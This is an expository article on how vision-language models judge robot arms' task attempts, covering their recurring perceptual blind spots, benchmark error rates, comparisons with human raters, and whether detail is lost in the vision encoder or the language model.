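# Perceptual blind spots of vision-language models judging robot behavior

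## How a vision-language model judges a robot's attempt

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and answers in text. Robotics researchers use VLMs to judge robots' attempts at tasks. The model receives a recording of a robot arm at work and the instruction the robot was given, and it outputs a judgment of whether, or how well, the robot carried out the instruction. These judgments contain errors that a person watching the same recording would rarely make. Some of these errors come from blind spots, which are kinds of physical situations that a model misreads repeatedly and in the same direction.

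Robot learning needs automatic judges because one experiment can produce hundreds or thousands of attempts, and the successes must be sorted from the failures. An attempt is one recorded try by a robot at one instructed task; papers also call it a rollout, episode or trajectory. In a simulator, software can read the position of every object, but on a real table there is only the recording, and having people watch every recording is slow and expensive. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), a benchmark of automatic judges, lists four uses for the verdict, each of which affects the policy, the learned program that chooses the robot's actions.

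- Reward: training adjusts the policy so that the judge's score rises.
- Data filter: only attempts that the judge passes enter the training data.
- Policy ranking: the policy with the most passes counts as the best.
- Retry signal: a verdict of failure sends the robot back to try again, the kind of recovery that Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, set out to support.

In all four, the surrounding system typically takes the verdict as the truth.

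The method dates to 2023, when Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, treated success detection as visual question answering, an established task in which a model answers a question about a picture. They cut recordings into clips of about seven seconds, kept eight frames of each, and attached a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert a medium gear?" Human raters supplied the correct yes-or-no answers. Flamingo, the VLM they used, scored close to chance in a simulated household until they trained it further on questions of this kind. After such training on recordings of a real robot arm, it scored 94 to 96% on gear insertion, though that test set included the training recordings, and about 90% from a camera angle it had not trained on. Luo (2024), in *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection*, applied the method to a small open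 model and found it robust to rewording of the task but less robust to changes in the picture. Newer general-purpose models are asked nearly the same question and do better than chance without special training.

### From the cameras to a number

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt by a small robot arm at a table. The table holds a brown toy monkey, lying on a light blue mat, and a folded yellow towel. The robot's instruction is to pick up the monkey and place it on the towel.

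A camera films the arm for about eight seconds. Many laboratories use several cameras, often with one on the robot's wrist. Some models accept the video file, while others need software to pick out still frames first. Navasardyan and colleagues gave such models 32 evenly spaced stills. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) uses ten frames, plus the final frames from any extra cameras. Some public datasets keep only the first and last frame of each attempt, so a model judging from them has to infer what happened in between.

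The model then receives the frames, the instruction and a question. Lee and colleagues ask for a score from 1 to 5, where 5 means that the final state meets every requirement of the task. The model writes its answer, and a program extracts the digit from the text as the attempt's label. For the monkey, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 Google DeepMind model trained on robotics data, gave the attempt a 5.

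In the last frame the gripper is still holding the monkey above the towel. Lee and colleagues then asked the same model to describe the video in detail. The model correctly described the mat, the monkey, the towel and the movement to the right, but it ended with the gripper "placing the toy onto the cloth", which the recording never clearly shows. Lee and colleagues are not quite consistent about how obvious the mistake is (they describe the toy as "obviously hovering" in the caption but call the final frame ambiguous in the text), but the video does not support a perfect score on either reading.

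A VLM produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a program can compute a score from those probabilities instead of using a written answer. *TOPReward* (2026) gives the model the statement that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether it is true. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the next token is "True". At a probability of 0.9 the reward is about −0.1, at 0.5 it is about −0.7, and it falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Chen's judge similarly compares two answer tokens and converts them into probabilities of success and failure. Both methods produce a graded score without asking the model for one. The score is still based on the probability the model assigns to a word, so somebody has to check against real outcomes whether 0.9 means that nine in ten such attempts succeeded.

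### Three kinds of label

The simplest label is binary, success or failure. It works for filtering attempts or signaling a retry, but it does not distinguish a robot that never touched the toy from one that dropped it an inch from the towel.

A progress score keeps that difference. On the five-point scale of Lee and colleagues, 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and 2 means a small, insufficient change. A 3 means good progress, but with one major requirement or several requirements unmet. A 4 means the object is in the right region and a single minor requirement is unmet. They chose this kind of label after testing alternatives in simulation, where policies learned faster from a learned progress score than from a learned success-or-failure reward. Using five steps instead of a continuous scale made little difference, and people can apply five steps more consistently.

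A model can also score progress for each frame instead of for the whole attempt. In GVL, the method from *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024), the model sees the opening frame as a reference point and then estimates a completion percentage for each of the other frames, in shuffled order. The frames are shuffled because, according to *ROVER* (2025), VLMs that receive them in order often ignore the quality of the attempt and report progress that climbs steadily from start to finish. Since most robot recordings end further along than they began, a model can look competent this way while making little use of the images.

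A preference label records which of two attempts, or two moments, is better. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used comparisons in *RL-VLM-F* because they found raw scores from these models noisy and inconsistent. They give the model two images and a description of the goal, and ask it to compare the images in its own words. A second prompt turns that comparison into a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no discernible difference. They discard pairs labeled −1.

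To get from comparisons to a reward, Wang and colleagues train a separate reward model, a model whose score the policy then learns to raise. It assigns a number r to each image, and a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to the labels:

P(second image preferred) = exp(r₂) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Equal numbers give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Training adjusts the numbers to fit the probabilities to the VLM's labels as closely as possible. *Real-World Offline Reinforcement Learning from Vision Language Model Feedback* (2024) applies the same labelling to images from a stored dataset. Because a preference only ranks one attempt against another, one of them wins even if both failed, and the label alone does not show that they failed.

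### Counting the errors

A judge makes a false positive when it calls a failed attempt a success, and a false negative when it calls a successful attempt a failure. Lee and colleagues show one of each from the same task, pulling out a drawer. In one attempt, the gripper slips to the side of the handle and the drawer stays shut, but Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scores the attempt 5 out of 5. In another, the drawer opens, but the model scores the attempt 2.

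Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is misleading whenever successes and failures are unequal in number. Suppose that out of 100 test attempts, 80 failed and 20 succeeded. Judge A answers "failure" every time without examining the attempts. Judge B examines each attempt and makes 20 false positives and 5 false negatives.

| | Failures judged correctly | Successes judged correctly | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
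|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.50 |
| Judge B | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 0.75 |

A judge that always gives the same answer can score highest on plain accuracy when most attempts have the same outcome. Balanced accuracy averages the share of failures judged correctly and the share of successes judged correctly, so that judge scores 0.50, the same as coin-flipping would on average.

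Navasardyan and colleagues tested RoboFAC-7B, a 2025 model built specifically to detect robot failures, on 30 failures and 30 successes. It labelled all 30 failures correctly but also labelled 28 of the successes as failures, so its balanced accuracy was ½ × (30/30 + 2/30) = 0.533. Its published accuracy was 0.806, but the published test set held 960 failures and 244 successes, so labelling every attempt a failure would score 0.797.

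For progress scores the usual measure is mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the judge's score and the human score:

MAE = (1/N) × Σ |judge's score − human score|

If people give four attempts 1, 5, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 5, 5, 3 and 3, the distances are 4, 0, 0 and 1, and the MAE is 1.25. A judge that misses by exactly one point on every attempt has an MAE of 1.00 and ranks higher, even though the first judge was exactly right on half the attempts and badly wrong on only one. A judge that is always one point too generous also gets the same MAE as one that is always one point too harsh, so MAE cannot show whether errors lean one way. Similarly, balanced accuracy does not show which of its two shares lowers the average.

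### Blind spots, slips and differences of standard

Any judge makes some random errors, passing some failed attempts and failing some successful ones, and over many attempts these partly cancel. Errors from a blind spot do not cancel, because the same situation produces the same wrong answer again. Telling the two apart requires sorting errors by direction and by the physical situation in which they occurred. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions a judge, Thea, whose errors were all false positives, which is hard to attribute to chance unless there were very few of them.

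Rewording the question can shift a VLM's errors from false positives to false negatives without improving its judgment much. The same work cites a test on simulated pick-and-place clips in which a VLM with a generic instruction passed 26.1% of the failures. After researchers tuned the instruction on three demonstrations, the VLM passed none of the failures but recognised only 68.8% of the successes.

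Some labels that look wrong have little to do with perception. A model makes a perceptual error when it does not register what happened, but it may also register everything and judge success by a different standard than a person would. People also differ in their standards. In the simulated household of Du and colleagues, human raters reached a balanced accuracy of only about 88% because they disagreed about which attempts had succeeded.

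*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) describes two robot attempts scored by three reward models. In the first, the robot had to pour nuts from a cup onto a plate, and some landed beside it while two of the models kept raising the score. Whether that attempt failed depends on how many stray nuts are acceptable. In the second, the instruction told the robot to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, so the attempt failed by the written standard, but all three models still gave high scores. Either the models did not register the collision or they gave it too little weight, and the scores alone cannot show which.

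A model's description of a video can help distinguish a perceptual error from a disagreement about the scoring standard. With the toy monkey, the description included a placement that the video does not clearly show, so a perceptual error is the likelier explanation. If the model had described a toy held in the air and still given a high score, the disagreement would have been about the standard. The labelling guidance by Lee and colleagues lists holding or releasing the gripper at the end among the requirements that can be minor, so a lenient reader might give such an attempt a 4, but hardly a 5. However, the description came from a separate query, so it is evidence of what the model detected but does not prove what produced the score.

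Navasardyan and colleagues found a clearer perceptual case. A robot was supposed to put food in a box, but its gripper never closed on the grapes. In one camera view the gripper seems to hold them, but the other two views show them still on the table. The judge had all three views and answered success. They also found cases that fit neither description well. In one, a toy was left at the opening of a drawer. The model's reasoning text considers whether the toy is in the drawer or only at its opening, which is the right question, but the model returns success without resolving it. They interpret this as a tendency to answer success when in doubt, based on an informal look at a small share of the errors, mostly from one model, Gemma-4-31B-it.

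Vision-language models that judge robots have five recurring blind spots. They miss failed grasps, as when the gripper closes beside a handle and the model reports a firm hold. They misread small spatial differences, such as "at" for "in" or "above" for "on". When an object is hidden from the camera, they assume a state that the images do not establish. They pass near-misses, which are failed attempts that look almost like successes, such as a peg that stops just short of full insertion. They also overlook mishandling, where the robot puts the object in the right place but knocks over or spills something on the way. These categories can overlap. For example, a model that judges the monkey above the towel to be on it both misreads a spatial relation and passes a near-miss.

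## How often the models are wrong, and how people compare

The best judge on FailBench misjudges about one in four robot attempts. Navasardyan and colleagues published the benchmark in September 2026 to test judges on recordings from many sources. Most earlier tests took all their attempts from a single collection effort, with the same robot, cameras and origin of failures throughout, so a judge could score well by detecting traces of how the failures were produced.

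### Thirteen judges, fourteen sources

Navasardyan and colleagues screened roughly 30 public datasets and kept 14, of which 12 show real robots and 2 simulated ones. Each dataset had to show a robot carrying a task through to the end, include outcome labels, and add a robot, a kind of task or a kind of failure that the collection lacked. They drew 2,197 attempts from these datasets, of which 1,176 failed and 1,021 succeeded. Every robot is an arm with a two-fingered gripper working at a table, so the results may not apply to humanoids or many-fingered hands.

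In most of the sources, the failures happened naturally, when a policy or a person steering the arm by remote control made a mistake. In others, people made mistakes on purpose or researchers constructed the failures afterwards. Navasardyan and colleagues say 75% of the failures are natural. That figure fits the share of all attempts that come from sources with natural failures (1,643 of 2,197). Among failures alone, the share is 72%.

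The labels come from the source datasets, which do not all define success the same way. In one large dataset, operators rated each attempt from 0 to 9, and FailBench counts a rating of 2 or higher as a success. In a set of kitchen tasks, a single abnormal frame makes the whole attempt a failure. Several sources had a middle grade, such as "suboptimal" or a 4 out of 5, and Navasardyan and colleagues left those attempts out. This makes the labels cleaner but probably makes the test easier, since it removes attempts that people found hard to grade.

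Six of the judges are general-purpose VLMs, two are trained for general robot work, and five are purpose-built failure detectors. All give a yes-or-no verdict. The main score is balanced accuracy, computed separately for each source and then averaged over the 13 sources that contain both outcomes. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.77 and Gemma-4-31B-it 0.75, while GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking both scored 0.69. The purpose-built detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.63. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemini 3 Flash from 2025, so these scores don't represent the strongest models of late 2026. The order of the top two reverses when all attempts are pooled, with Gemma at 0.76 and Gemini at 0.74.

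The same model can look nearly reliable or nearly useless as a judge, depending on where the recordings come from. This table shows the two leading models' results on seven of the sources.

| Recordings | Attempts | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma-4-31B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled arms, 15 groups of skills | 300 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| A policy on low-cost arms | 300 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Policies in a simulator | 300 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
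| Remote-controlled assembly | 124 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Policies under test at several laboratories | 100 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| A policy moving items between bins | 80 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Mistakes made on purpose | 60 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Assembly is the hardest source for the panel as a whole, and no judge exceeds 0.60 on it. The staged mistakes are the easiest. Gemma is wrong about one time in twenty on the staged mistakes but closer to three in ten on the bins, so a developer who tested it only on the staged mistakes would underestimate its error rate on the bins.

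Some of the scores in that table are imprecise, though, because they are based on few recordings. The bin recordings contain only 13 successes, so a different verdict on one of them changes the score by almost four points. Navasardyan and colleagues also ran both models a second time on uncropped recordings, as the baseline for another experiment, and Gemma's score on the laboratory tests was 0.80 instead of 0.70. On a set of 30 staged household failures, which has no successes and so no balanced accuracy, Gemini caught 12 in one run and 17 in the other. Gemini's average over the 13 sources stayed at 0.77. The averages are therefore fairly trustworthy, but a gap of a few points on one small source is not.

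### Different mistakes, but not independent ones

If judges make different mistakes, a vote among several of them should cancel some of the errors. Navasardyan and colleagues measured how much two judges' errors overlap by dividing the number of attempts that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. For example, two judges with 500 errors each, 200 of them in common, have an overlap of 200/800, or 0.25. Identical errors would give 1. The average overlap across all 78 pairs of judges is 0.28.

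That overlap seems low, partly because the judges favour different answers, which has little to do with what they perceive. RoboFAC-7B almost always answers "failure", so nearly all its errors are on successful attempts. A judge that leans towards "success" errs mainly on failed ones, so the two are rarely wrong about the same attempt. The overlap between RoboFAC-7B and the smallest Qwen model is only 0.04. The highest overlap, 0.82, is between RoboFAC-7B and ViFailback-8B, another detector that answers "failure" almost regardless of the recording.

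The stronger judges' errors overlap by 0.2 to 0.3. If two judges each erred on a quarter of the attempts, independently of each other, their errors would overlap by about 0.14. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma have an overlap of 0.27, about twice that, so they share more errors than they would by chance.

A majority vote of the three strongest judges confirms this. It scored 0.78, against 0.76 for the best single model in that comparison, at roughly three times the cost. If the three had erred independently at their measured rates, the vote would have scored about 0.82, and all three would have been wrong together on about 40 attempts instead of the actual 134. Some attempts are hard for all of these models or have the wrong label, and voting cannot fix either problem.

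### A five-point scale instead of yes or no

RoboRewardBench, which Lee and colleagues released in January 2026, tests models on the 1-to-5 progress score. It contains 2,831 attempts, and its results cover 22 models. One thousand attempts come from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on the same type of robot and the person running each test scores the outcome. The rest come from Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations.

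Those demonstrations nearly all succeed, so Lee and colleagues had to create failures from them. One method was to pair a video with a new instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot shows only partial progress if the new instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and none if it is to clean the pot. They also cut videos short while keeping the original instruction. GPT-5 mini described the videos, planned the new instructions and checked the resulting scores. One person then reviewed the score of each test example, and examples with rejected scores were removed.

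All the models below date from 2025. The first column of figures shows the MAE averaged over all the datasets in the benchmark, and lower is better.

| Model | MAE, all datasets | MAE, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

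A judge that answered 3 every time would have an MAE of 1.2 if the five scores were equally common. The better models had errors about a third lower than that, while the two weakest of the 22 did worse, at 1.485 and 1.607. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 came 11th despite its robotics training. The newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 both scored worse than GPT-5. The only model ahead of GPT-5 mini, with an MAE of 0.665, was an 8-billion-parameter judge that Lee and colleagues trained on examples from the same pipeline.

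GPT-5 mini's second place is somewhat suspect because the model helped write the labels used to grade it, and the people who checked those labels saw its reasoning before they decided. On the RoboArena attempts, where the scores began as human ratings, its lead over the small open Qwen model disappears. This would be expected if GPT-5 mini were partly agreeing with its own labels on the manufactured examples, but it could have other causes.

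As on FailBench, a model's error depends heavily on the dataset. Lee and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 0.283 for GPT-5 on one set of household tasks and 1.366 on a set of tabletop tasks with a different robot. Gemini 3 Pro's error ranges from 0.37 to 1.491.

### Why the two sets of scores do not convert

An MAE of 0.85 can't be converted into a balanced accuracy, because a judge that scores every attempt one point too low has a poor MAE but may still separate successes from failures perfectly. The benchmarks also contain different kinds of failures. Most in FailBench are attempts that a robot actually failed, whereas many in RoboRewardBench are successful attempts paired with the wrong instruction. To catch a wrong instruction, a judge mainly has to notice which object moved and where it went.

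The benchmarks share some material, so their rankings can be roughly compared. Navasardyan and colleagues took 100 attempts from RoboRewardBench, counting scores of 5 as successes and scores of 2 and 3 as failures. On that sample, Gemini 3 Flash reached a balanced accuracy of 0.86, and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained by Lee and colleagues reached 0.71. On the full RoboRewardBench, the order is reversed. The trained judge ranks first, and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash ranks twelfth with an MAE of 0.917. A model's rank on one of these benchmarks is therefore a poor guide to its rank on the other.

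*OSCAR* (2026), a paper on a model that generates video of robots at work, uses GPT-5 as its judge and checks it on 100 real RoboArena recordings, half of them successes. GPT-5 was given 32 frames of each recording and agreed with the human label on 78 of them. It passed only 5 of the 50 failures but rejected 17 of the 50 successes. Navasardyan and colleagues noticed a tendency to answer "success" when in doubt, mostly in Gemma. That tendency does not hold for all VLMs, since GPT-5, with a different prompt, made the opposite error more often.

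### Would a person do better?

Lee and colleagues call these models' errors "simple mistakes that are easy for humans to catch". Few would dispute that for the shut drawer that was scored 5 out of 5, but they did not measure how often people catch such errors. The rate can't be calculated from their reviews, because each attempt had only one reviewer, who saw the proposed score and an argument for it before deciding. People tend to accept a proposed score in that situation.

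FailBench has no human baseline either. Its human labels often come from someone who stood beside the robot, such as the operator who ran the test, and could check up close whether the peg had gone in. Someone with only the recording might do worse. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected about a quarter of the benchmark by hand and replaced any attempt that had a wrong or ambiguous label with another from the same source. They do not report how many they replaced. Some faulty labels presumably remain in the other three quarters, which limits how well any judge, human or model, can score. If one label in twenty were wrong, a flawless judge would score about 0.95.

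Studies in which people did judge robot videos give a partial picture. Agreement between two people is the easiest thing to measure, usually as Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that guessing would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 is full agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

People can agree closely when the criteria are written down. For *Evaluating Uncertainty and Quality of Vision-Language-Action-enabled Robots* (2025), two engineers sorted successful attempts into high, medium and low quality, using rules such as how many drops or collisions each grade allows. Their κ was 0.85, which would mean agreement on 90% of the attempts if the three grades were equally common. They already knew the robot had succeeded and were grading how smoothly it worked, which is a different task from spotting a failure.

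*RoboGaze* (2026) compares VLM judges with people on computer-generated videos of robots, using human agreement on 180 of the videos as the target. Its own judge combines several VLM agents with a final critic that checks their findings. With the strongest model, this judge closed 83% of the gap between ordinary step-by-step prompting and human agreement, so people were still ahead. Standard VLM judges raised many false alarms and correctly cleared only 17% of the flawless clips on average. Generated video has its own oddities, such as a hand passing through a cup for a fraction of a second, so the comparison may not hold for real recordings.

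*SafeStage* (2026) comes closer to giving an error rate. Reviewers watched 240 simulated attempts, each with a written safety requirement, and marked each one safe or unsafe without seeing the verdicts of the benchmark's automatic evaluators. The published precision and recall imply nine disagreements. In seven of them, the evaluators flagged a violation and the reviewers saw none. Some of those may be false alarms, but *SafeStage* warns that people can miss brief contacts and small gaps in rendered video, which VLM judges also have trouble with.

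People can also decline to answer. Chen collected 200 public clips of robot attempts, each from a different dataset, and had one person label them. For 65 of the clips, almost a third, the labeler could not tell whether the task had succeeded. A model or a person forced to answer yes or no on those clips would have been guessing.

When people had to choose, the disagreements that can be counted ranged from about 4%, between the *SafeStage* reviewers and the automatic evaluators, to perhaps 10%, between the two engineers. The human raters in Du and colleagues' simulated household did slightly worse, with a balanced accuracy of about 88%. The best FailBench judge is wrong about 25% of the time. People are probably better than the models, and the gap is obvious on plain cases such as the shut drawer, but its size is less certain because these figures come from different recordings and questions.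 Measuring it would require people to judge the FailBench recordings with the same camera views and no access to the robot.

### The newest judges

The most recent scores come from a single-author preprint by Chen (October 2026), which introduces RoboJev-27B, an open judge, and compares it with four current commercial models. The first two columns show balanced accuracy, and the third shows plain accuracy.

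| Judge | Low-cost arms (268 attempts) | Unfamiliar laboratories and robots (459) | Public clips with a clear outcome (135) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% | 92.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% | 94.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 92.5% | 74.4% | 92.6% |

The comparison favors RoboJev, which saw at least ten frames of each attempt, while the commercial models saw only four, all from one camera. RoboJev had also trained on other recordings of the same low-cost arms, with some labels supplied by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Chen also acknowledges looking at the test sets while developing the model. Even so, RoboJev's lead over GPT-6 Astra on the low-cost arms is within the margin of error. On the public clips, the five judges' scores differ by only one or two attempts, not counting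 the 65 unclear clips.

Whether the new models have overtaken the old ones depends on which column is compared. The low-cost-arm recordings come from ArmnetBench, which is also one of the FailBench sources, where Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.71 and Gemma 0.78. Some of the large jump to 93% could come from easier failures rather than progress. Chen's test covers all seven policies, including weak ones that may fail in more obvious ways, while Navasardyan and colleagues used attempts by only the most successful policy.

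The results in the middle column are less encouraging. The recordings come from a test collection that Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) assembled in *ROBOMETER* to check their reward model on scenes it had not seen in training. FailBench includes 120 attempts from the same collection, with the labels checked by hand and partly successful attempts removed. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.83 on those attempts, while the four newer models scored between 0.74 and 0.79 on Chen's larger selection, with fewer images. Neither comparison is controlled enough to show how much the models have improved in a year, but on unfamiliar robots the newest ones still err about as often as the top model on FailBench did overall.

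Part of the remaining error depends on where the cut-off between success and failure is set. Chen asked each commercial model for a probability of success and counted anything from 50% up as a pass. He also reports the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, which doesn't depend on the cut-off. On the unfamiliar robots this is 0.861 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.862 for GPT-6 Astra, although their balanced accuracies differ by four points. Adjusting the cut-off on a few local, human-labelled attempts could close much of that difference, but it would not correct the roughly one in seven success-failure pairs that each model ranks the wrong way round.

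No single test covers the current models of all the large developers. Chen's comparison includes no Gemini model, and neither FailBench nor RoboRewardBench includes a Claude model. FailBench also has no OpenAI model later than GPT-4o, and the newest OpenAI and Gemini models in RoboRewardBench are GPT-5.2 and the Gemini 3 previews. So neither benchmark's published tables include any of the four commercial models that Chen tested.

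## How small details are lost between the camera and the verdict

When a gripper closes just beside a drawer handle, the only evidence of failure may be a gap a few pixels wide. That gap can be lost at any of several steps between the camera and the verdict. Software picks frames out of the video, shrinks them to a size the model accepts, and divides each one into small squares called patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns the patches into lists of numbers. A language model then takes those lists, along with the instruction and the question, and writes the verdict. Simple arithmetic gives a fair estimate of how much detail the first steps lose. It is harder to establish whether the encoder or the language model loses more.

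### Pixels and patches

*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares ten versions of common vision encoders, all of which take square images between 224 and 384 pixels on a side. Suppose a camera frame is 1,280 pixels wide and the gap between gripper and handle is 10 pixels wide. If software shrinks the frame to 336 pixels wide, the gap shrinks to about 2.6 pixels, and its edges blur into the metal on both sides.

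Some models avoid much of that loss by cutting a large image into tiles. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4o's high-resolution mode uses 170 tokens for each tile of 512 × 512 pixels. If the tokens divide the tile evenly, each covers about 1,542 pixels, or a square roughly 39 pixels on a side. A 10-pixel gap in a random position falls entirely inside one such square with probability (39 − 10)/39, or about 74%. With squares 28 or 32 pixels on a side, the probability would still be 64% or 69%.

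A gap inside a single patch isn't necessarily lost. The encoder turns each patch into a long list of numbers, which can record a dark strip between two light shapes. But the encoder has to record the gap in that list, because comparing one patch with the next won't reveal it. Navasardyan and colleagues estimate that the evidence of a seated peg or closed jaws takes up a few dozen pixels in a shot of the whole workspace. That is 2 or 3% of one 39-by-39-pixel square, so nearly all of the square is irrelevant to the verdict.

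### Between one frame and the next

A model that receives 32 evenly spaced stills from a 60-second clip gets one about every 1.9 seconds (60/31). If the object slips in the gripper and the slip is visible for half a second, the chance that a frame shows it is 0.5/1.9, or about one in four. The chance falls sharply with longer clips or fewer frames. The table gives it for 32 frames and for the ten and four frames that Chen's comparison used, assuming even spacing from the first frame to the last.

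| Frames | 8-second clip | 60-second clip |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 100% | 26% |
| 10 | 56% | 7.5% |
| 4 | 19% | 2.5% |

Even when a frame catches the slip, it shows the object only slightly lower in the jaws than in the previous frame, so the model has to compare the two to notice the change.

Missing the moment of failure matters little if the failure leaves a lasting trace, such as a toy lying on the table at the end. Two of the FailBench sources supply only a start and an end frame from each camera, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.84 and 0.79 on them, slightly above its overall average. Every failure in the second source involves the wrong object, final state or final place, which an end frame can show. Sparse frames are a bigger problem when the final state looks right but the mistake happened along the way.

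### The encoder or the language model

A wrong answer looks the same whether the encoder dropped a detail or the language model failed to use it. Rewording the question can't recover a detail the encoder dropped, but if the encoder kept it, a better prompt, a highlighted region or more training of the language model might help.

Tong and colleagues argued that the encoder loses small details. Many open VLMs use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained to give an image and its caption similar lists of numbers. Captions seldom mention small visual details, so two images that differ only in such a detail can get nearly identical lists. To find such pairs, they compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone. They kept pairs with a similarity above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 is the maximum.

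The benchmark has 300 questions about 150 pairs of images, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, so guessing would earn 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. Every model except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the guessing rate, and GPT-4V was more than 50 points behind people.

Bigger encoders helped with only two of the nine kinds of detail in the test. For the positions of objects relative to each other, which matter a lot in judging a robot, no encoder matched more than 5 of 15 image pairs to their descriptions. Higher resolution didn't help. One encoder, SigLIP, averaged 37.8% with 224-pixel images and 37.0% with 384-pixel images. VLMs built on CLIP tended to do worst on the kinds of detail where CLIP did worst, with a correlation above 0.7. This is good evidence that encoder failures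 carry through to the answers. But Tong and colleagues chose the pictures because CLIP confuses them, so the results are little evidence of how common these failures are.

Later in 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion with much simpler pictures. In one test, they showed models two filled circles on a blank canvas and asked whether the circles touched or overlapped. This is about as close as a general test comes to asking whether a gripper touches a handle. Four commercial models of that year got between 76% (GPT-4o) and 94% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) of the answers right. They did worst when the circles were touching or nearly touching, although GPT-4o made some mistakes even when the gap was as wide as a circle's radius. Image size made little difference, even though the narrowest gap was about 3 pixels wide in the smallest images and 8 in the largest. A lack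 of pixels therefore doesn't explain these errors well.

They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as its input, to tell from the encoder's output in two small open VLMs whether the circles overlapped. The probe was right more than 99% of the time, while the complete VLMs were right 73% and 84% of the time. A second comparison also suggests that errors arise after the encoder. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision share an identical encoder, but the one with the much larger language model was far better at naming a circled letter in a word.

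However, the probe had the advantage of training on 8,880 pictures of exactly this task, whereas the VLMs were simply asked the question. The probe's success proves that the encoder's output contains the information, but not that a general-purpose language model could easily extract it. The test images, which show two circles on a white canvas, also have none of the clutter of a robot's workspace.

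Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suspect that details are lost because the encoder processes the image before the model receives the question. *Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model doesn't correct this because, in most current VLMs, the image tokens come before the question and each token can draw only on earlier tokens. The model therefore represents the gripper the same way whether the question is about its color or what it is holding.

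#### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most of the later work also points to the language model. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared open VLMs with a direct readout of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and finding the same point in two images. The VLMs often did little better than chance where the readout did well. Probes at every layer did about as well as the encoder alone, which suggests that the details were not fading on the way through the model. Tuning the prompt brought only small gains. Fu and colleagues also trained each component of the VLM separately, and training the language model helped most.

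*Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) examined attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on some tokens more than others. It found that the deeper layers of VLMs give more attention to the part of the image that contains the answer than to the rest, even when the model's answer is wrong. It also reports that highlighting those parts raised accuracy in four model families without retraining. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B was shown a doctored picture of an animal with three legs. It attended to the legs but still miscounted them, probably because it had learned how many legs such animals normally have.

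The same thing could happen to a judge trained mostly on videos of robots finishing their tasks, although neither study tested robot videos. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) found a related weakness with visual illusions, where many models kept the same answer after an edit to the picture changed the correct one.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers a reason why some details go unused. In tests of matching shapes, faces and parts of objects, VLMs did much better when the things they compared had names. The model can convert a nameable thing into a word and reason with that word, but its descriptions of things without names are unreliable. The exact offset between a jaw and a handle has no name, unlike a mug or a drawer. If this explanation is right, judges should be better at noticing that the robot picked up the wrong object than that it barely missed the right one. Training on the specific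 task did improve the models' visual comparisons, so the weakness isn't permanent.

Veikherman and colleagues estimated how many errors come from each source. They asked two open 7-billion-parameter models about the color, material or shape of objects in photographs, and used probes to check whether the correct answer was present in the model's representation of the image. It was present for 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's.

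Since a probe can be wrong too, they also calculated a lower limit. They added noise to the object in the image and counted how often the probe then found no evidence. They assume that the probe would find nothing at least that often when the evidence is truly absent. This gives:

share of errors with unused evidence ≥ 1 − (share with nothing found in the original image) / (share with nothing found in the noisy image)

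For LLaVA, the first share is 15.6%, and the published limit implies that the second is about 69%. The evidence is therefore truly absent in at most 0.156/0.69, or about 22.5%, of LLaVA's errors, and present in at least 77.5%. For Qwen, it is present in at least 61.0% of errors.

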